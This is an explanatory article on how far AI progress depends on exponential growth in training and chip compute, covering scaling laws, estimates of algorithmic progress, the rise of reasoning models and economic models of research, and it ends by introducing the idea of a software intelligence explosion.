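# How far AI progress depends on exponential growth in compute, and what changes if that growth slows

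## What is growing exponentially, and how fast is it growing now?

Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs that hold billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by *training*, in which a computer processes enormous amounts of text, images or practice problems and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. Training takes a vast amount of arithmetic, and running the finished system adds to it. People in the field call the computing power used for both *compute*. Since about 2012, the developers of the leading systems have multiplied their compute several-fold in most years, their spending has climbed almost as steeply, and the systems have become far more capable. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement depends on the extra compute. The answer matters because nobody can multiply money, chips and electricity several-fold a year for very long.

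Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run's compute is the total FLOP its chips perform over the whole run. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on the inputs to AI, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and training GPT-4 (2023) took 2.1 × 10²⁵, about 70 times as many.

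The computing capacity of a company, or of the world, is best measured as a rate of work (like kilowatts) rather than an amount of work (like kilowatt-hours). Chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them all into *H100-equivalents*, named after the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures are based on chip specifications, and performance on real workloads can fall well short of them, by different amounts on different chips.

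AI labs use their chips to train the models they will release, to run experiments that test ideas but never become products, and to do *inference*, which means running finished models for users or the lab's own staff. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research (training and experiments) and inference in 2025. In 2024, research had the larger share, and most of that share went to experiments. The best-known growth series tracks final training runs, so it covered less than half of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

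### Yearly factors and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Either a yearly factor or a doubling time describes how fast it grows. For a yearly factor *g*, the doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 ÷ log *g*, so growth of 5× a year means doubling every 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699, or about 5.2, months. Conversely, a doubling time of *T* months means a yearly factor of 2 to the power 12/*T*, so doubling every nine months is about 2.5× a year.

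Over six years, growth of 5× a year compounds to a factor of about 15,600, while growth of 2.5× a year compounds to about 240.

### The current rates

The first three rates in the table are from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026. The rate for OpenAI's chips is calculated from Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and the last row from Epoch AI's record of the largest data centres.

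| What is growing | Factor per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× (about 6× in 2023) | 9 months | since 2024 |
| Cost of a frontier training run | 3.5× | 6.6 months | not stated |
| All the compute OpenAI uses | about 4× | 6 months | 2023 to 2025 |
| Largest single AI data centre | 3.3× | 7 months | since August 2024 |

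Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth in training compute among the top five language models of their day is 4× to 6× a year. If a developer publishes the size of the model and the dataset, the number of operations can be calculated almost directly. If it publishes the hardware and the training time, researchers multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time, and an assumed share of peak speed that the chips achieve. The two methods can agree well. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) counted the operations used to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and got 4.7 × 10¹⁷. The hardware method, based on two graphics chips running for five and a half days at a third of their peak speed, gave 5.0 × 10¹⁷.

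For many leading models, developers now publish neither set of facts. In those cases, Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not use the method for reasoning models, because part of their performance comes from the compute they use to work through a problem at length before answering. Its list of the largest models therefore has no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it marks the figure for Claude Opus 4 as speculative. In Epoch's wider database, *Data on AI Models*, a speculative entry may be off by a factor of 30 in either direction.

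The data are thinnest for the most recent models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says in a note that there is little information on closed models after early 2025. Epoch AI still names Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute grew by a factor of 1,600 from GPT-3 to Grok 4 in just over five years, or 4.2× a year, which is near the bottom of the interval. Not every flagship model follows the trend. Each whole-number generation of GPT up to GPT-4 used around 100 times the compute of the one before, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains.

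The estimates for 2026 are mostly outsiders' guesses. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong forum discussion, calculates that 300 megawatts can run about 200,000 H100s, which at 40% of peak speed perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in three months. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, on the same forum, gives the same figure for the largest models of 2026, though the two estimates may well not be independent. That is 2.6 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The figure is compatible with growth of 5× a year and also with much slower growth, because a twofold error in one estimate is as large as the difference between a year at 5× and a year at 2.5×. If growth in training compute had slowed sharply during 2026, the public data would probably not show it yet.

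Estimates of chip sales are more reliable, since chip companies report revenue to investors. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's earnings commentary to divide the company's revenue among chip types, then uses prices to estimate the number of chips. Epoch AI says most of these estimates are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 either way. They also ignore the retirement of old chips and the time it takes to install new ones. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

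The estimated growth rate of chip sales also depends on the start date. In January 2026 Epoch AI fitted a single trend to every quarter since 2022 and got 3.3× a year. The newer figure of 2.5× leaves out the surge of 2023, when buyers rushed for Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT, so the drop is poor evidence that growth slowed in 2026. There are some signs of further slowing since 2024, but Epoch AI finds them statistically insignificant and suggests they may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

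Training cost has the weakest evidence of the series. Epoch AI's dashboard puts its growth at 3.5× a year but doesn't give a method. The same page lists GPT-3 at $2 million, GPT-4 at $40 million and Grok 4 at $500 million, or growth of about 3× a year. An older Epoch AI estimate, based on each run's share of the cluster's cost, was 2.4×. These rates can be roughly checked against growth in training compute, since compute per run equals money per run times compute per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that compute per dollar of chip spending has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the observed growth in training compute, while 2.4 gives only 3.6. The higher figure therefore seems better for recent years.

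Training runs have grown about twice as fast per year as chip sales. Labs can sustain this gap for a while by training for longer and using a larger share of the world's chips.

### Four things that "flattening" can mean

People who say that the compute curve is flattening may mean that the yearly growth factor is falling, or that spending, yearly additions of chips, or the total stock of chips has stopped rising. These are very different events. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips, counted as all chips sold so far, tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so about 13 million were added that year. The table extends these round numbers under five assumptions, as an illustration rather than a forecast.

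| Assumption | Additions in third year (millions) | Stock after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additions keep growing 2.5× a year | 208 | 53 | 136 | 344 |
| The yearly factor falls to 2× | 107 | 47 | 100 | 207 |
| Spending on chips stops rising | 44 | 40 | 69 | 114 |
| Additions stop rising | 13 | 33 | 47 | 60 |
| The stock stops rising | replacements only | 20 | 20 | 20 |

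If compute grows by a lower yearly factor than before, its growth is still exponential. The line bends on a chart with a logarithmic axis, where steady exponential growth is straight, but it keeps getting steeper on an ordinary chart. "Slowdown" is a fair word for this, though compute keeps growing.

If spending stays flat but each dollar buys 49% more computing power than it did a year earlier, additions still grow by 49% a year, and after three years the stock in the example is almost six times its starting size. Growth stops being exponential only when additions stop rising. The stock then grows by the same amount each year, so its yearly growth factor falls from 1.67 in the first year to 1.4 in the second and 1.29 in the third.

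The stock of chips would stay flat if the industry bought only enough to replace the ones that wear out. Labs could still train new models every year, but they could no longer make each run much larger than the last without taking chips from other uses.

### How the 2018 curve bent

Growth of this kind has slowed before. In 2018, OpenAI plotted the largest training runs since 2012 and found that their compute had doubled every 3.4 months, which is 11.5× a year by the formula above (OpenAI rounded it to ten). Compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program of 2017. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, would have given a factor of 7. OpenAI granted that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it could last several more years and that it would be a mistake to be confident of an early end. Within two months, Carey (2018) replied in *Interpreting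 AI compute trends* that runs growing at that speed would quickly become unaffordable.

OpenAI's compute trend stopped holding almost immediately. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a forum post, found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while OpenAI's trend implied about ten doublings.

In its 2022 paper *AI and Compute*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, extended the old trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months. It found that the cost of one model would pass the gross domestic product of the United States in June 2026, or in May 2027 if compute per dollar doubled every two years. The supply of chips would run out even sooner, because by December 2025 a single model would need every graphics chip in every data centre for three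 years. If CSET had undercounted the chips by a factor of ten, that date would move by only about a year, since a factor of ten is just over three doublings.

Only one of CSET's two conclusions has held up. CSET correctly expected that the pace would not last, because of the cost, the limited supply of chips, and the data traffic between processors in very large runs. If the largest runs had stayed on OpenAI's trend line after AlphaGo Zero, a March 2023 model would have taken about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 4,000 times what GPT-4 took. Grok 4 cost $500 million, far less than a year of American output.

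But CSET also expected progress to come far more from efficiency than from massive increases in compute, and developers made those increases anyway. The report described a hypothetical GPT-4, a hundred times the size of GPT-3, that would need at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and about $200 million. The real GPT-4 arrived a year later, using roughly half that compute and, by Epoch AI's accounting, costing a fifth as much. Training compute was still growing exponentially, but by about five times a year rather than the ten times OpenAI had measured. Even so, the top models' compute has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020, according to Epoch AI's figures.

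## How much of AI progress has come from more compute?

Developers kept paying for larger training runs because they could predict what the extra compute would buy. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its *loss* measures how wrong the predictions are. For a model with N adjustable numbers (parameters), trained on D pieces of text, researchers describe the loss with a formula called a *scaling law*:

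L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow, and researchers find the constants A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to finished training runs. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. If the model and dataset grow in the right proportion, the removable part of the loss therefore falls as a power of compute, so multiplying compute by a given factor cuts it by about the same percentage each time. If ten times the compute removes a third of this error, removing a third of what is left takes 100 times the original compute.

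Test scores follow a similar rule. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. After allowing for release date and developer, they found that ten times the training compute multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 2.2 (adding 0.79 to its natural logarithm). A model that gets half the questions right would score 69% with 10 times the compute, 83% with 100 times, and 91% with 1,000 times. The third tenfold increase adds less than half as many percentage points as the first and requires a hundred times as much additional compute. Each tenfold increase takes 17 months when training compute grows 5× a year, and would take 30 months at 2.5× a year.

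### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

Models also improve because researchers find better methods and better data. This is usually called *algorithmic progress* and measured by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same performance. If a new method halves the compute needed, the developer's *effective compute* doubles. Algorithmic progress is hard to separate from growth in compute because new models usually have both more compute and better methods than old ones.

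In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with published losses on standard texts. They changed the scaling law so that a parameter or a piece of text counts for a fixed percentage more each year. If a 2020 model has a lower loss than a 2015 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, they attribute the difference to algorithms. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a factor of 2.7 a year.

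"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates by extrapolation that algorithms multiplied effective compute about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, actual compute supplied a little under 60% of the combined growth. The paper also uses Shapley values, a technique from game theory, to divide credit for the improvement in the models' predictions. The credit a factor gets can depend on whether it is added before or after the others, so a Shapley value averages over every order. This gave compute 60% to 95% of the credit, depending on which two models were compared. Compute's share was highest for the years when developers were scaling up fastest. It was 93% between an early transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) in 2018 and GPT-3.

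The method assumes that algorithms improve at a steady rate, and by the same factor for small and large training runs. It counts better data as algorithmic progress and leaves out everything developers do to a model after its main training. It also treats all labs as equally skilled at any given date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges that this last assumption could seriously distort the estimate, citing an argument by researcher Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. No later model in the dataset matched an earlier one using anywhere near 22,000 times less compute.

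In newer estimates, algorithms account for more of the progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. (The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, uses the same approach with different units.) To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models within three Meta families. Meta had trained the different sizes in each family with the same recipe, so the differences in capability should come from compute alone. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, and about 0.30 of that would have happened with no growth in compute, so compute accounted for roughly 45% of the improvement.

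The result depends heavily on which family of Meta models is used. Compute's estimated share is about 53% with the Llama 2 models and 27% with the Llama 3.1 models, and the full range of uncertainty runs from about 10% to 80%.

Mertens and colleagues reach a very different figure, attributing 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Their choice of models explains much of the gap. They compare GPT-4.5, from February 2025, with the best model in the first part of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B. Compute grew almost 5,000-fold between the two models, while shared algorithmic progress was worth a factor of 7.5. But Llama 2 70B was well behind the frontier. Epoch AI gives it an ECI score of 114, against 126 for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The midpoints of the study's two periods are about 20 months apart, and compute growing 5× a year would increase only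 about 15-fold in that time. With that increase and the same factor of 7.5 for algorithmic progress, compute's share would be just under 60%.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it estimated algorithmic progress at about 3× a year. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measured how quickly the least compute any model had used to reach each capability level fell. The table shows compute's share of progress under several estimates, assuming training compute grows 5× a year. That share is the logarithm of 5 divided by the logarithm of the total growth in effective compute.

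| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Compute's share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), main training only | 2.7× | 62% |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 59% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 47% |
| Epoch AI's best guess, all training | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | 41% (29% to 70%) |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | 37% to 28% |

MIRI's figures are a poor guide to progress at the frontier, because they measure how little compute developers need to match a level that someone has already reached. One way to catch up is *distillation*, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, which would have been impossible without the larger model.

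For frontier models, then, the most reasonable estimate seems to be that compute accounts for 40% to 60% of progress, with wide error bars. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* reports similar informal guesses. Anson Ho, who led both of the Ho studies, put the share of software at about 50%, and the forecaster Eli Lifland put it at 55%. This split may understate the role of compute, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the measured algorithmic gains up to 2023 came from methods that help more in larger training runs.

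### What happened after September 2024

More recent events offer a better test, because for a while the best models improved quickly although their training runs hardly grew.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In *pre-training* it learns to predict an enormous body of text, and in *post-training* they teach it to be useful. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Developers train reasoning models with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This teaches the model to reason at length before it replies.

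Scaling up post-training was very cheap at first. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that new post-training techniques gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needed $20 million and $2 million. Tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and when post-training is only 1% of the budget, tripling it raises the total by 2%.

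GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 after a very large pre-training run, disappointed many people. Its ECI score of 138 was still about two points above the trend for models without reasoning, so scaling up pre-training was improving models about as much as before. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had reached 143 two months earlier, and in August 2025 GPT-5 scored 150 with less training compute than GPT-4.5.

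Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, or larger, because this would have taken too many experiments and too much new training data while competitors were pressing hard. Chips were also scarce. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundredfold increase like those between earlier GPT generations, would have used about half of them for three months.

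Other labs made similar choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models, including OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest runs kept growing during this period, but they didn't clearly produce the best models. On the scale in Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper, o3 is 0.91 units above GPT-4. The paper's slope implies that tripling the compute accounts for only 0.18 of that, or roughly a fifth.

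Compute in the final training run barely grew, but compute helped in ways that this figure misses. A reasoning model uses more compute for every answer. OpenAI was also spending much more on research. Epoch AI estimates, partly from projections, that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for experiments and training in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also thinks there is some chance that o3 learned in part from the outputs of GPT-4.5, in which case a large pre-training run contributed to it.

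Meanwhile, measured AI capabilities began improving faster. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a system's *time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons had been doubling about every seven months, but during 2024 they may have started doubling about every four.

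Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether such changes were more than noise. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later models. For the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. The three measures that showed acceleration are weighted heavily towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, so the acceleration may be narrower than the headline figures suggest.

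The timing is also a little uncertain. Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper dates the change to about April 2024, some months before o1, though their method often detected accelerations in artificial data that contained none.

Compute growth didn't speed up to match: the largest training runs kept to their earlier trend, and growth in chip sales slowed.

### A lasting speed-up or a one-time gain

One conclusion is that AI capabilities can improve faster without faster growth in compute. Researchers found a better use for the compute they had, and they may do so again. On this view, slower compute growth would slow progress less than the scaling laws imply.

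A less hopeful explanation is that reinforcement learning added little to total compute only because labs had been doing so little of it. Suppose pre-training takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110. Another tenfold increase brings it to 200, and a third to 1,100. By then, scaling reinforcement learning further means scaling the whole compute budget. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, labs were increasing this kind of training tenfold every four months. In September 2025, Epoch AI judged that such growth probably couldn't last much more than a year.

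How much this matters depends on how reinforcement learning responds to compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that the share of problems a model solves, R, follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (M − R₀)/(1 + (H/C)^s)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting success rate, and M is the ceiling on that rate. H is the compute at which the model gets halfway from R₀ to M, and s sets how steep the curve is. When C is much larger than H, the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks as a power of compute, as loss does in pre-training.

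*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this curve with a simpler rule, in which success rises by the same amount each time compute grows by the same factor. Both fitted the data very well, and the levelling-off appeared only at a late stage that most training runs with limited compute never reach. In mathematics, the rules also reliably predicted results at up to twice the compute used to fit them. They were less reliable for coding and planning, and doubling is a small increase when labs scale compute by factors of ten. Under either rule, steady gains from reinforcement learning still require exponential growth in compute, as they do in pre-training.

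Some evidence suggests that the period when post-training took little compute is ending. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing blog and so a weak source, reports that the coding company Cursor spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train its base model. The leading labs don't publish how they split compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

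AI companies appear to be making their training runs larger again. When Epoch AI explained GPT-5's modest compute in September 2025, it predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra arrived a year later, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. If those chips were only as fast as H100s, three months at 40% of peak speed would come to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4 used. The chips are newer and faster than H100s, but the length of the run isn't public. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that 400,000 are planned for what comes next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", so its progress evidently didn't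 come from reinforcement learning alone.

The forum estimate of around 10²⁷ FLOP for 2026 models supports the same conclusion. *My picture of the present in AI* applies that estimate to Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud. Josh You had not expected a pre-training run of that size until 2027.

All this favours the view that reinforcement learning gave labs a large, one-time improvement for relatively little compute. Another method that needs little compute at first could give a similar boost, but nobody can plan when it will be discovered.

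The top ECI score rose at about 15 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5, and at about the same rate between GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. If reasoning had brought only a single jump, growth should have fallen back towards 6 points a year, so the gains from reasoning lasted for at least 21 months. But under Epoch AI's forecast, labs could keep scaling reinforcement learning as a small part of the compute budget until roughly the end of 2026, and they were already returning to larger runs by then. This record doesn't settle the matter because nobody has yet seen how fast reasoning models improve when reinforcement learning is a large part of the budget and the budget stops growing.

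## Would better algorithms keep coming if compute growth slowed?

Algorithms might improve more slowly if compute growth slowed, because some methods save a lot of compute only in very large training runs, and researchers usually need experiments that use a lot of compute to find out which new ideas work. Dividing past progress between compute and algorithms can make the two look independent.

### Methods that pay off at scale

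Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that by 2023 algorithms had multiplied effective compute about 22,000-fold, but they didn't identify the innovations responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify them. They took a small transformer, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most swaps changed the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the tested innovations together, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of only 7.9. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the innovations overlap. Adding published estimates for three changes the team hadn't tested, including better data, raised the total to about 76 and left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

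The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

The gap widens because the two designs follow scaling laws with different exponents. Suppose the removable part of the loss falls as C^−x for the LSTM and as C^−y for the transformer, where C is training compute and y is larger than x. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(y/x), so the transformer's compute advantage grows as C^(y/x − 1). If an innovation leaves the exponent unchanged, its advantage is the same at every scale. The changes to transformers since 2017 seem to be of this kind, because a transformer with the old components improved with compute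 at almost the same rate as a modern one.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to early transformers improves efficiency by a factor of 352, better balancing model size and data by 3.7, and all the other changes they counted by 2.6. Together, these factors multiply to about 3,400. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total when measured logarithmically.

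Gains of this kind keep growing only while training runs keep growing. The paper gives the example of a series of transformers with a fixed design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but it stays at twice that of a slightly simpler transformer because the design never changes. If compute took twice as long to double, the apparent gain of 63% a year would fall to 28%.

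The evidence for this is suggestive, but it relies on extrapolating the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude in compute, as Epoch AI points out. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the same two changes still accounted for most of the gain. But they acknowledge that the LSTMs might have scaled better with more careful tuning.

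Better data could explain much of the measured progress instead. Epoch AI thinks data quality matters a great deal, partly because capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and methods that need scale can't easily explain that. If so, slower compute growth would hold back progress less. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, and their record stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

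A separate team found a similar pattern. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that three methods that work at any scale together cut the compute needed for a model of 165 million parameters by a factor of about 3.5. The paper puts the gain from the transformer design at 10 to 50 times in large models, but that range comes from earlier literature, not from the team's tests.

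DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, shows how much a developer can do with less compute. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on faster chips. But Josephson argues that the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale. DeepSeek used about a tenth of Meta's chip-hours, but it was still training a very large model.

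### Why new ideas need experiments

Small tests can mislead when a method's value depends on scale. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs, dates from 2019. Its benefits weren't obvious until models grew, because early tests mainly used small models, where memory was not a major problem. Conversely, Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale.

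Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe the role of experiments with a standard equation from the economics of growth:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the level of algorithms, meaning the number by which they multiply training compute to give effective compute, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. E is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent λ describes how much extra experiments help. If λ is 1, twice the experiment compute gives twice the progress at that moment. If λ is below 1, some of the extra work duplicates what others are doing. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. (The symbols have nothing to do with the A and β of the scaling law.)

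Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of E, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of A, so:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Algorithmic progress settles at this rate whether it starts out slower or faster. If it is slower, the number of experiments grows faster than ideas get harder to find, so progress speeds up. If it is faster, the reverse happens and progress slows down.

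In this model, algorithmic progress gradually fades if experiment compute stays constant, because each new idea takes more experiments than the last. If the growth rate of experiment compute halves, the rate of algorithmic progress eventually halves too.

Algorithmic progress would take time to slow. Suppose experiment compute has been growing 4× a year and then slows to 2×. The rate of algorithmic progress would fall halfway to its new level in about seven months if λ is 1, and in 14 months if λ is 0.5. The effect of a compute slowdown on algorithms could therefore go unnoticed for a while.

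### Adding researchers

The equation above assumes that only experiment compute limits progress. Whitfill and colleagues also give a version with research labour, L, in which E^ε · L^(1−ε) replaces E. The exponent ε is the weight on compute, and algorithms now settle at this rate:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × [ε × growth rate of E + (1−ε) × growth rate of L]

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the numbers for OpenAI after November 2022. The company's compute spending was growing about 3.7× a year and its staff about 2.3×. They took algorithmic progress to be 3× a year, and put ε at 0.67 because roughly two-thirds of research spending went on compute. These figures imply that λ/β is about 0.95. (Whitfill and colleagues use the same estimates but attach the 0.67 to labour, apparently by mistake, which makes algorithms look less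 dependent on compute.)

If compute growth fell to half its rate, from 3.7× to 1.9× a year, while staff kept growing as before, algorithmic progress would fall from 3× to about 2× a year. Staff growth would offset some of the effect of slower compute growth, but less than half. If the cause were a shortage of money, labs would probably hire more slowly too, and staff growth would offset less.

All these inputs are rough estimates. Staff counts include people who do no research. OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and competitors, whose researchers and chips do not appear in its accounts.

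### Can researchers replace compute?

The formula with ε assumes that labour can make up for missing compute to a particular degree. Economists measure that degree with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is how strongly a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute. If σ is 1, the lab doubles its compute per researcher. If σ is 2, it uses four times as much. If σ is 0, it keeps the same mix, because the two inputs only work in a fixed proportion, just as a firm with ten trucks gains nothing from an eleventh driver.

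When σ is above 1, a lab with a fixed stock of chips can keep speeding up its research by adding researchers, who choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. When σ is below 1, extra researchers eventually have to wait for chips. The formula with ε is the case where σ is exactly 1.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, for AI research. They used 27 lab-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how compute per employee changed as compute got cheaper relative to wages. They got 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. When they defined the compute input differently, the same data gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate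 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that compute and labour only work in fixed proportion.

The first definition counts raw compute. As the price of compute fell steeply relative to wages, labs used so much more of it that it took up a larger share of their spending. Companies behave this way when one input can replace the other.

The second definition counts how many experiments a lab could run at nearly the size of its largest training run. Each computing operation was getting cheaper, but the largest runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as a company does when it can't manage without an input.

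Neither figure deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each lab spent on experiments, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every lab and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that experiments used more compute than training that year. The assumption makes the second result especially unreliable, because it forces the number of near-frontier experiments to be constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

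The first result is also fragile. Another way of calculating compute prices lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold. Labs also had a reason to buy more compute that was unrelated to wages, since larger models were better.

Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Such a trial would directly measure how much discovery depends on compute, which these studies try to infer from prices.

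### Could AI research speed itself up on fixed compute?

How well research labor can substitute for compute matters more once AI systems do the research. A lab can hire human researchers only so fast, but it can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, and better algorithms let the same chips run more copies. Those copies may then find even better algorithms. If each round goes faster than the last without more chips, the result is a *software intelligence explosion*.

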